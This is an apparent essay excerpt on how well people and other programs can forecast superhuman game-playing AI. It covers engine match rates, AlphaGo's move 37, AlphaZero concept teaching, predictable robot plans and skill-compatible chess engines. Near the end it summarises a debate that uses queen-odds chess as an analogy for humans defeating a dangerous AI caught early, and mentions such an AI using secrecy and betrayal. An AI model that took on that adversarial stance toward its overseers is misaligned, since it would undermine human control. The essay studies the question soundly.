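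The forecast of the result has its own target and track record because it can stay useful long after the forecast of the moves is no longer useful. The number of cases also matters: 53 out of 120 is 44%, but with so few positions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 53%.

The record also applies only to this engine under these conditions. If its programmers release a new version or someone gives it an hour per move, the forecaster should say that the hit rate comes from the old setup until there are enough new positions to check.

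## How often people pick or predict an engine's move

The numbers in the example horizon statement were invented, but researchers have measured how often people and chess engines choose the same move. Most of these measurements come from research on cheating. A player who secretly copies an engine matches its moves unusually often, so investigators need to know how often honest players match them.

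### Match rates by rating

Regan's seminar notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3*, define several measures. Each compares the move a person played with an engine's list of moves, ranked from best to worst:

- A *first-choice match* counts only the move at the top of the list.
- An *equal-value match* also counts any move with exactly the same value as the top one.
- A *top-three match* counts any of the first three moves.
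- A stricter version counts a top-three move only if it is at most half a pawn worse than the best.

Suppose an engine values both the capture 36.axb5 and the queen move 36.Qb6 at 1.2 pawns and lists the capture first. The bishop move 36.Be4 comes third, at 0.5 pawns. A player who chooses Qb6 has an equal-value match but not a first-choice match. A player who chooses Be4 has an ordinary top-three match but not a strict one, because the move is 0.7 pawns worse than the best. Regan thinks the strict top-three measure best reflects chess skill. First-choice matches are closest to a forecast, since the engine would play the move at the top of its list.

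*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) measured how often players chose the engine's top move in tournament games from 2006–2009. The two players in each game had nearly equal ratings, and the engine was Rybka 3, which led a major rating list at the time.

| Players' rating | First-choice match rate |
|---|---|
| 1600 (good club player) | 42.9% |
| 1800 | 45.4% |
| 2000 | 46.1% |
| 2200 (master) | 48.3% |
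| 2400 | 51.8% |
| 2600 (grandmaster) | 54.2% |
| 2700 | 56.3% |

Even the club players did far better than the 3% expected from random guessing. Match rates rise slowly with rating. By the Elo formula, a 2700 player would score about 99.8% against a 1600 player, yet their match rates are only 13 percentage points apart. The rates for players of the same rating have also been fairly stable. Players rated 2600 matched Rybka on 53.0% of moves in the late 1970s and 54.6% in the early 1990s.

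The 56% figure describes agreement between players of roughly equal strength, because Regan and Haworth limited how deeply Rybka searched. They estimated its strength at that depth at 2650–2700, about the level of the best players in the sample.

Later studies used stronger engines. Regan's *A Strange Horizon* (2019) compared 10.6 million moves with the choices of Stockfish 9, and found that novices matched the engine on about 35% of moves and world champions on over 60%. At the Chess Olympiad in September 2024, the highest-rated group of players, averaging 2770, matched Stockfish 16 on 65% of moves, according to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+*. These rates aren't directly comparable with the rates for Rybka, because the engines and their settings differ.

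In the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan estimates that the engine, at the settings used for the recent data, plays at a strength of 3100–3200. That is well above any human, so the 65% describes people agreeing with a more capable player.

It is also close to the most anyone could expect, since even leading engines agree with each other only about 75% of the time at these settings. A single engine often changes its choice when it gets more time, and Regan points out that more time couldn't improve its play otherwise. If the match rate kept rising with rating in a straight line, it would reach 100% only at a rating above 5000, but Regan doubts that even perfect play would earn a rating beyond the 3800s.

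### Why match rates are indirect evidence

The players in these studies were trying to win, not to predict what an engine would do. Treating their moves as forecasts assumes they would expect the engine to play the same moves they chose. Someone trying to forecast could do better by allowing for the engine's habits, or worse by misjudging them, as observers did in 1997 when they expected Deep Blue to go after pawns because it was a computer.

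The match rate between human and engine moves is the same whichever side is treated as the predictor. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* found that a strong version of the engine Leela matched human moves 40% of the time, whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The study used Leela to predict the humans' moves, but the 40% can also be read as how often those people would have predicted Leela's move by guessing the move they played themselves.

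Easy positions, such as a chance to recapture a queen, raise the rate because almost everyone finds the engine's move. Regan and Haworth's model accounts for this by giving a move a higher probability of being chosen when it is clearly best than when it is barely better than the alternatives. When five moves are about equally good, each should get roughly 20% of the choices.

Some figures in Regan's 2025 slides suggest how much difficulty varies within a game. Regan estimated players' ratings from the quality of their moves alone, sorted by how long they had thought:

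| Players | Moves made within 10 seconds | Moves that took 5–10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors rated 2000–2200 | 3235 | 1460 |
| Children under 8, average rating about 1600 | 2860 | 650 |

People play quickly when the right move is obvious and slowly when they are in trouble, so quick moves are mostly ones that an engine would choose too. Hurrying didn't make the children play better. An average match rate combines easy and difficult positions, so a forecaster who is right 55% of the time overall may do much worse in the difficult ones, where a stronger player's advantage matters most.

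Memorised openings also push the rate up, because strong players know long sequences of good opening moves by heart and many study them with engines. Regan and Haworth therefore skipped the first eight turns of each game. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci skipped the first ten and everything after move 60 in *Computers and chess masters* (2024), a study of 11.6 million decisions. Memory doesn't seem to explain the seniors' quick moves, though. When Regan left out everything before turn 16, the estimate for moves made within 10 seconds hardly changed, at 3220.

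Players may also have learned to choose moves more like engines do. Bilalić and colleagues compared moves played from 1985 to 2021 with those of Stockfish 16. Among the world's top 20 players, the share of identical moves rose with the strength of the best publicly available engine (correlation 0.75). Among the top 20 players over 65, the correlation was only 0.18. This fits the idea that training with engines makes people play like them, but two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated whatever the cause.

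Other effects push the rate down, including ties between equally good moves. Slides for *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* report that when exactly two moves tied for best, players chose the one Rybka listed first almost 60% of the time. This is probably because that move looked better early in the search, and Rybka kept it first after the other caught up. A forecaster could therefore do better than 50% on some ties by naming the move that looks better at first glance.

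Players who are far ahead or far behind also make larger errors by the engine's evaluation. A player who is winning easily may choose a simple, safe move even if they suspect the engine would play something sharper. That move counts as a mismatch with the engine, though the player might have predicted the engine's move correctly if asked.

### From a match rate to a forecast horizon

Despite these problems, match rates give a rough idea of how far ahead someone could forecast an engine's exact moves. Suppose a forecaster has a 55% chance of being right about each move, close to the rate for grandmasters in Regan and Haworth's sample. If the hits are independent, the chance of getting five in a row is

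$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05.$$

At the club player's 43%, it is 1.5%.

The same approach gives a horizon in terms of skill. Suppose the forecaster writes down a line of moves for the engine before it plays the first one. They give the first move a probability of 55%, the second $0.55^2$ or 30%, the third $0.55^3$ or 17%, and so on, each time spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other 32 legal moves. The next table shows their Brier skill relative to giving every legal move the same probability, if the forecaster knows the opponent's replies and every move after the first wrong one is also wrong. The horizon is the last move with a skill of at least 0.05.

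| Chance of a hit on each move | Five hits in a row | Skill on 1st / 2nd / 3rd move | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (club player) | 1.5% | 0.17 / 0.03 / 0.00 | 1 move |
| 55% (grandmaster) | 5.0% | 0.29 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 2 moves |
| 65% (elite player in 2024) | 11.6% | 0.41 / 0.16 / 0.06 | 3 moves |
| 75% (another leading engine) | 23.7% | 0.55 / 0.30 / 0.16 | 4 moves |

Even another engine would correctly predict only about four moves ahead. In a real game, the forecaster must also predict the opponent's replies, which reduces how far ahead they can forecast. At 55% accuracy per move, the chance of correctly guessing all of the next ten moves, five by each side, is about 0.25%.

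But correct predictions are probably not independent. Regan and Haworth's model treats each turn separately, but they acknowledge that a player's consecutive moves often belong to one plan. Easy and difficult positions may also come in stretches. Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time in easy stretches and 30% of the time in hard ones, and the two are equally common. The average is still 55%, but the chance of five correct predictions in a row rises to about 17%. Almost all of those runs come from easy stretches, because the chance in a hard stretch is only 0.2%.

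A spectator who forecasts one move at a time doesn't become less accurate as the game goes on. If they expect a queen move and the engine captures a pawn instead, they can look at the new position and forecast again, and their chance of being right about the next move is still 55%. Over a 40-move game they would expect to get 22 moves right, while their chance of writing down all 40 correctly beforehand would be about 1 in 24 billion.

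Weather forecasters benefit in the same way from each new set of observations, so their forecasts for the next day don't get worse from one year to the next. A person who has to approve an entire line of play before seeing the first move doesn't get this benefit.

### Asking people to predict an agent

For *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) recruited 86 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science. Participants watched an agent play a larger version of tic-tac-toe, with 36 squares in a 9-by-4 grid, in which the first player to get four in a row won. At four points, they predicted which square the agent would take next, then saw its actual move.

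| Prediction | Square the agent took | Correct answers, out of 86 | Average loss in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F2 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 2 | D2 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | G2 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | E2 | 80 | 0.9 |

The overall hit rate was 28%, but this average describes none of the four predictions well. Someone guessing among the empty squares would be right about 3% of the time, so two or three people out of 86 should have succeeded by luck. On the second and third predictions, the participants did no better than that. The last one was easy because E2 completed a row of four. (The paper also gives 89.5% for this prediction, which would be 77 people instead of 80.)

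The hit rate doesn't show how close the wrong guesses were, so the last column gives the *loss in rank*, which is how far down the agent's own list of squares a person's guess was. It is 0 for the agent's first choice, 1 for its second, and so on. (The figures are averages of the results for the study's eight groups.) Random guesses would have had a loss of about 15. On the second prediction, only three participants named the right square, but 62% chose G3, which was among the agent's top four, so most had a reasonable idea of what the agent was looking for.

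Rank can exaggerate the importance of a miss when several squares are nearly equal. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore also measured *loss in value*, the difference between the agent's values for its top square and the square the person named. A square's value is the agent's estimate of its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The agent's top two squares had values of 0.212 and 0.201 on the first prediction, and 0.244 and 0.201 on the second. A person who named the agent's second choice was one rank off both times, but the loss in value was about four times as large on the second prediction.

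A third measure scores a whole group. It ranks the squares by how many people chose them, then compares that ranking with the agent's, giving more weight to the top-ranked squares. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers modified the standard formula because it gave only 0.57 to a group in which everyone had named the right square. That group's list had a single entry, and the formula counted the missing lower entries as disagreements.

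The groups saw different charts of the agent's scores, or none. They did not differ significantly in how often their predictions were exactly right. When predictions were scored by loss in rank, a group that saw two kinds of chart did worse on the first prediction. That difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), so it is weak evidence that the charts misled anyone.

It is also unclear whether this agent was more capable than the people predicting it. It was a small neural network that scored every square in one pass, without searching through possible replies. The researchers created many randomly altered versions and kept the ones that performed best, but didn't report how well any of them played against people. Some participants suspected that the agent was moving at random, and one found it hard to "get myself to think like agent Sky". Participants received $20 however well they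 predicted, so they had no financial reason to try harder.

The study shows that people can struggle to predict an unfamiliar agent, whether or not it plays better than they do. Using fewer options didn't solve the measurement problem either. Koujalgi and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 124 people predicted which of four areas on a map an agent would attack. Some of the 14 decisions were still so easy or so hard to predict that most people gave the same answer.

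No published experiment appears to have asked people to forecast a superhuman engine's moves and then scored their forecasts. The closest may be one in which grandmasters solved puzzles based on the play of the chess engine AlphaZero, but they were looking for the best move rather than predicting the engine's.

Such an experiment would be easy to design. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), 304 people watched recorded board games between humans and spread five clicks over the legal moves to show where they thought a player should go next. Putting three clicks on one move and one each on two others amounts to giving probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. If people instead watched an engine's games and showed where they thought it would move next, researchers could check their forecasts for calibration as well as accuracy.

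### Move 37 and move 78

The most famous unexpected move by a machine came in Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win.

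According to Google, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". This estimate came from a neural network in AlphaGo that had learned to predict the moves of human experts. People sometimes quote it, wrongly, as the chance that AlphaGo would play the move.

With base 2 instead of natural logarithms, the logarithmic score measures surprise in bits. Here it is $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits, about as surprising as a fair coin landing heads 13 times in a row. The board had about 325 empty points, and a forecaster who gave each of them equal odds would have been surprised by only 8.3 bits. So on this move, someone who assumed that AlphaGo would play like a human expert would have done worse than someone who knew only the rules.

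People remember that one move because it was so unusual, so we can't use it to estimate how often human habits would have predicted AlphaGo's other moves.

Moves this improbable are also less rare than they sound, because there are so many of them. If 200 of the 325 empty points each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a human expert's next move, together they have a 2% chance, so an expert would play one of them about once every 50 turns. A player who picked points at random would play one on more than half of their turns, and would lose badly.

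Google DeepMind gives the same 1 in 10,000 figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost, so a move's rarity alone doesn't prove superhuman skill. Both moves were impressive because they were rare and they worked, and the estimate of human play measures only how rare they were.

AlphaGo chose move 37 because its other calculations rated the move highly, even though it predicted that a human would be unlikely to play it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) explains how this could happen. AlphaGo used its predictions of human moves to decide which moves to examine first. As it examined a move more often, it relied less on that prediction and more on its estimate of who would win from there. It had learned to judge positions partly by playing against itself, so it could find value in moves that people rarely made.

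The essay concludes that move 37 wasn't inevitable. AlphaGo's search was partly random and might never have examined the move closely enough to rate it highly. A second AlphaGo, trained separately, might not have learned to favor such moves. So even someone with an exact copy of the program might have had to run it many times to forecast the move, and report how often it chose each option. If the copy had played move 37 in half of those runs, seeing the real AlphaGo play it would have been only 1 bit of surprise.

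## Making a stronger player easier to anticipate

Vinge's principle rests on the reasoning that someone who could always predict an engine's moves could play as well as the engine. This suggests two ways to make a stronger player easier to predict. One is to teach people to think more like the machine, which makes them better at the task. The other is to change the machine to do more of what people expect, which may make it worse.

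### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether top grandmasters could learn ideas that appear in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

AlphaZero can't describe its ideas, so the researchers looked for them in its neural network, which turns each position into thousands of numbers. They defined a *concept* as a set of weights for those numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They found concepts in three steps:

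1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably depend on something the program learned late in its training.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated best with worse lines from the same search.
3. They looked for weights that gave the best line a higher score than the worse ones at every step, while using few of the numbers. For ideas about preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the best line had to score lower.

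Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters. For the first, *teachability*, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples, tested it on the rest, and compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

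The second filter was *novelty*. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

One of the puzzles illustrates such a concept. White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3 (9.Be3), a natural square that helps control the center. AlphaZero chose g5 (9.Bg5), predicting that Black would attack the bishop by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreated to e3, which produced the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn was on h6.

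That pawn move weakens the defenses around Black's king. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White still comes out ahead because the pawn is on h6, and would be losing otherwise. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but doing it to prepare a queen sacrifice like this one surprised the grandmaster.

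A forecaster who expected the bishop to end up on e3 would have been right but would have missed the reason for the detour.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in three phases:

1. Each looked for the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, with four puzzles for each concept.
2. They studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines.
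3. They tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores also show how often each grandmaster would have predicted AlphaZero's move by naming the one they would play themselves.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
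| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| **Total (derived from the rows above)** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), gives the fourth grandmaster's second score as 44%. That would be 7 of 16 and would make the total 24 of 52.

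Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

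The cause of the gain is harder to identify because there was no control group. Phase 2 may have taught the grandmasters specific concepts, or only that the natural-looking move was usually wrong. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles in phase 2. They had used a similar control for the neural network, training it on random positions.

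The puzzles were also unusually hard, since the researchers had picked positions on which even two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. In ordinary games, elite players choose a leading engine's move more than half the time. If positions like these came up on 5% of turns, raising the hit rate on them from 25% to 47% would raise the overall rate by only about one percentage point. However, those turns may be where AlphaZero gains its advantage.

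Some misses were closer than the scores suggest. According to the 2023 preprint, grandmasters sometimes named AlphaZero's move and then rejected it. A player who gives their own choice 40% and AlphaZero's move 35% gets no credit for a hit, but their logarithmic score is 1.05 (lower is better), compared with 4.61 if they had given AlphaZero's move 1%. Because the grandmasters were looking for the best move, they might still have expected AlphaZero to play one they rejected.

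### Robots that take a clearer route

A robot can also make itself easier to predict by choosing its first actions carefully. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, studied a robot that has to visit several targets in any order. An observer knows the task but not the order. A plan's *t-predictability* is the probability that the observer correctly infers all the remaining actions after seeing the first *t*.

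In one of their examples, a robot's shortest route through five targets starts at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of the other three remains unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, an observer can easily guess that it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

To calculate *t*-predictability, the researchers assumed that people expect shorter routes but aren't certain the robot will take the very shortest one. Each possible way of finishing gets a weight, which shrinks exponentially as the remaining distance grows. The predictability of the actual finish is its own weight divided by the total weight of all the possible finishes:

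$$P_t = \frac{e^{-\beta c}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta c_j}}.$$

Here $c$ is the length of the robot's remaining route, the $c_j$ are the lengths of all the routes it could take to finish, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the observer expects short routes.

Suppose a robot can go to one of two first stops, each 2 meters away. It can finish in 10, 10.2 or 10.5 meters from the first, and in 11, 14 or 15 meters from the second. It always takes the shortest finish, and $\beta$ is 1. The next table shows the probabilities the observer would give to what the robot does.

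| Robot's route | Length | First stop | The rest, after seeing the first stop | Whole route, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12 m | 86% | 41% | 35% |
| Clearest after one stop | 13 m | 14% | 94% | 13% |

The clearer route is 1 meter longer and its first stop is a surprise, but after that stop the observer can be almost sure of the rest. Before the robot moves, the shortest route is easier to predict. A robot's plan therefore has to depend on when people will make their forecasts.

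In the online study, 200 participants, not counting those who failed an attention check, watched robots visit zero, one or two targets and then guessed the order of the rest. Each person saw three robots: one that took the shortest route, one that made its plan clear after one target, and one that did so after two. People predicted best when the robot had planned for the number of targets they saw, though after two targets the difference between the second and third robots wasn't statistically significant. The formula also predicted which routes people would find easy, with a correlation of 0.87 between its probabilities and their accuracy.

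People didn't always like the robot that was easiest to predict. The one that planned for two targets often made strange opening moves, which confused and frustrated them even when they had seen both. One participant who had seen fewer thought it "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose".

In the in-person study, 14 people steered a small robot by smartphone while a larger one visited five power sources. They had to jam the sensors at each of the larger robot's last three stops before it arrived, so they needed to guess the order. They succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot made its plan clear after one stop than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the robot that made its plan clear.

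These results probably overstate the usual benefit, because the researchers chose layouts for the online study where the formula predicted a large improvement, and took the in-person layouts from the same set. They don't report how much longer the clearer routes were. The method doesn't limit the extra length, because it picks the most predictable plan among all those that complete the task. It counts the length of the route after the first *t* steps but not the length of those steps, so it could choose a long detour at the start if that made the rest of the route obvious. Fisac and colleagues suggest planning for several observation points at once, which would make the method less likely to choose such detours.

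The method also needs an observer who can recognize a good way to finish. The researchers expect $\beta$ to be smaller for harder tasks, where people are worse at telling good plans from bad ones. In the example, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the predictability of the clearer route's ending from 94% to 41%.

### Chess engines for weaker partners

A chess engine may play a brilliant move that leaves a weaker partner with a position they can't handle. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines that account for such a partner.

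The tests used two kinds of team chess. In the *tag-team* game, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak player makes it, and the two can't consult. In *hand and brain*, the strong player (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player (the hand) chooses how to move a piece of that type.

The weak partner was a version of Maia, a neural network that learned from millions of online games to predict human moves. This version imitates players rated 1100, who are stronger than only about a fifth of the players on the website Lichess. The standard strong partner was Leela, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, running at a strength of about 3050. The researchers compared it with three alternatives:

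- The *tree* engine searches ahead using only Maia's judgment of moves and positions.
- The *expector* engine simulates the next two moves, including what the weak players might do, and picks the move with the best average result.
- The *attuned* engine is a copy of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams that each paired Leela with Maia.

All three beat Leela in the tag-team game when both sides had the same weak partner, but lost badly to it in ordinary chess. The last column gives those losses as rating differences, calculated with the Elo formula.

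| Engine | Tag-team score against Leela's team | Score alone against Leela | Derived rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% | Roughly 900 points |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14% | About 315 points |
| Attuned | 55% | 12.5% | About 340 points |
| Attuned, trained only on Leela's moves | 52% | 36.5% | About 95 points |

The attuned engine gives the clearest estimate of how much strength an engine loses by becoming more compatible, because it started out as Leela. It lost about 340 points, which would still leave it at around 2700, near the level of the best human players. The version in the last row learned from Leela's moves in the team games but not from Maia's. It kept more of its strength and gained less as a partner, so the amount of strength an engine loses seems to be adjustable.

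The other two gaps are harder to interpret. The tree engine was never as strong as Leela, so it didn't give up 900 points. The expector engine used a fifth as much search as Leela to judge each position, which probably explains some of its weakness.

Being weak isn't enough to make an engine a good partner. In the tag-team game, a team with a second copy of Maia in the strong partner's place scored only 7.5%.

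Some of the improvement came from setting traps for the other team's weak player. A version of the expector engine that only set traps scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own partner scored 57%. Helping works, but a good tag-team score doesn't necessarily mean an engine has become easier to follow.

Hand and brain gives more direct evidence about predictability. The brain's intended move matched the one Maia would have made without guidance on 44% of turns with Leela as the brain and 60% with the tree engine. The tree engine's team also scored 60% against Leela's team. But complete agreement is the wrong goal, because a strong partner's corrections improve play enough to justify some disagreement. When Maia chose every move alone, it scored only 40% against the team with Leela as the brain.

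Compatibility also depends on the partner. The researchers replaced Maia with a version of Stockfish that was just as weak but made different kinds of moves. The expector and attuned engines, both designed for Maia, then scored only 44%. The expector engine did better with 23 models of individual Lichess players, with a median score of 53.3%, even though it used a general version of Maia to predict their moves.

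These weak partners were all programs. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested whether Maia still plays like a person when its teammate leads it into unfamiliar positions. It found that Maia captured, gave check and castled more often than Leela, as expected from known human habits. But people also tend to overlook backward moves, and Maia didn't avoid them. Maia is therefore a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for a weak human player.

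### People playing hand and brain with an AI

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 members of a chess club played hand and brain with a version of Maia rated 1500. Their ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. Before every move, they could either name the piece and let the AI move it, or let the AI name the piece and move it themselves.

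Naming the piece the AI must move makes its move easier to predict. If White has 33 legal moves and 6 of them are knight moves, naming a knight raises the chance that a random guess matches the AI's move from 3% to 17%. But the AI can no longer play any of the other 27 moves, even if one of them wins the game.

Several players used the role this way. One began limiting the AI's options after an early move lost a knight. Another named pieces "to force the AI to do what I want it to do". But choosing a piece also meant predicting how the AI would use it, which one player described as "double thinking".

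When the AI named the piece, participants had to work out why it had chosen that one. One wondered whether there was "some deeper reasoning" behind a puzzling choice. Two became convinced that the AI sometimes played badly on purpose. The researchers hadn't told participants the AI's rating, and a surprising move can look like deep strategy or sabotage to someone who doesn't know how strong the player is.

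The players didn't learn to trust their AI partner, Maia, very much, even though they won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4 against computer opponents with ratings close to their own. On average, they scored their trust in Maia at 3 out of 6 and their satisfaction at 2.7. Imitating human play therefore didn't make Maia a comfortable partner for everyone, and may even have made it harder to rely on, since Maia also imitates human mistakes.

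Players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. In the positions the researchers analyzed, the move after a switch lost 0.79 pawns on average, compared with 0.60 when the player kept the same role. Players may have switched when they were confused, so this doesn't show that switching caused the worse moves.

All the players had the same partner at the same strength, so the experiment can't show what is lost by making an engine more compatible. Nargund and colleagues could measure that by having people play with both Leela and an attuned engine as partners, comparing the team's results with each, and asking people to predict each engine's moves.

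### Does predictability cost capability?

An engine that already finds the best move can't improve its results by limiting itself to moves people expect. It does just as well when the expected move is as good as any other, which is common enough in chess that an engine can become somewhat more predictable without playing worse.

An engine could also play whichever move people most expect among those within 0.02 pawns of its first choice. Over 40 moves, it would lose at most 0.8 pawns this way, by its own estimate. The benefit would depend on how often it has nearly equal moves to choose from. It wouldn't help in a position like the bishop puzzle, where the whole advantage depends on a move that people don't expect.

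The attuned engine's lost rating points and the robots' longer routes both suggest that larger gains in predictability reduce performance. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a possible reason by studying a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that contribute most to its strength. The network seems to play well partly by using ideas that people don't have. That doesn't prove its moves are harder to predict, though, since it could use those ideas and still choose a move that people expect.

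Teaching the grandmasters made AlphaZero easier for them to anticipate, at least on those puzzles, without changing AlphaZero. Making a machine weaker doesn't reliably make it more predictable. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* concluded that the usual ways of weakening an engine don't make it play like people of a given rating. Maia matches human play better because it learned from human games.

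Whether predictability hurts performance also depends on whose performance matters. The attuned engine is worse than Leela at chess but better at winning with a weak partner. Fisac's robot took a longer route, and the person working with it succeeded more often. In both cases the person or weak player had to do part of the work, so an action they could follow helped more than a slightly better one they couldn't.

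That advantage disappears if the machine can do the whole job alone. Leela would do better making every move itself than sharing the game with either Maia or a club player. The 340 rating points would then be a real loss, and the engine's owner would have to decide whether being able to anticipate its moves is worth losing more games.

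## Predicting who wins, and where that failed

An engine's owner may not need to predict its moves if the result is predictable. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2830 has an expected score of about 1.6 points in 100 games against Stockfish 16, which is rated 3544. The engine would win about 97 of those games if the player's points all came from draws, and about 98 if they all came from wins. Someone who always predicted an engine win would therefore be right about 97% to 98% of the time, whereas elite players correctly choose the engine's next move about 65% of the time.

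### How reliable is the 1.6%?

Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would change the forecasts for their games against humans but not for their games against each other. If engine ratings are 200 points too high relative to human ones, the player's expected score is 4.9%. If they are 200 points too low, it is 0.5%. Only games between humans and engines can show how far off the engine ratings are, if at all.

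The choice of pool can change a rating by hundreds of points. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) rates one version of the engine Leela from its blitz games (a few minutes per player) against strong humans. The same games gave the bot a rating of about 2582 using its opponents' blitz ratings from FIDE (the international chess federation), 2860 using their Lichess ratings, and 3036 using their Chess.com ratings.

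Strong players now seem to face top engines mostly in handicap games, so there is little recent evidence from games without a handicap. In an older match, the grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version of Leela, with one win and six draws, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*. That 9% score corresponds to a rating gap of 400 Elo points. The last human win against a top engine came almost a decade before 2016, according to an informal essay, *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*

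Large upsets happen between humans. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) covers a game in which the young Thai player Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn beat the grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. If Esipenko's rating was about 2700, the formula gives Liukasemsarn an expected score of 0.8%, or up to 8 wins in 1,000 such games. Chess sites rarely report on the games without an upset.

### Beating Stockfish with an extra queen

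In a game at *odds*, the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested how large a handicap an amateur would need to beat Stockfish 14. An online calculator put titotal's FIDE rating at about 1100, which implies a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning from an even start. But titotal thought the real chance was lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

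| Stockfish starts without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| A queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games |
| A rook | 1 win and 1 draw in about 50 games |
| A knight | No wins in a few games |

titotal played safely and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, an extra queen gives a lead of 39 points to 30, or 30%. If both sides then lose all their knights and bishops, the lead becomes 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped less because it usually stays in the corner until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

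titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat any level of intelligence, and that humans might have such an advantage if they caught a dangerous AI early. But titotal also acknowledged that the experiment reveals very little about how large that advantage would have to be outside chess, where the more intelligent side could use secrecy, new technology and betrayal.

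One reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, gave titotal a 1% chance of winning any given game at queen odds. Over the ten games, that forecast had an average logarithmic score of 4.15, much worse than the 0.69 for predicting 50% each time. The reader had expected titotal to play like an ordinary 1100-rated player, without a strategy designed for the handicap.

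Other readers thought the results mostly reflected a weakness specific to Stockfish. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies, so it doesn't favor traps that a perfect player would avoid. One reader had noticed that in losing endgames, Stockfish's king often runs away to delay checkmate as long as possible, which makes the win easier for the opponent because the king no longer helps defend. Stockfish also had little or no training in positions where it starts without a queen.

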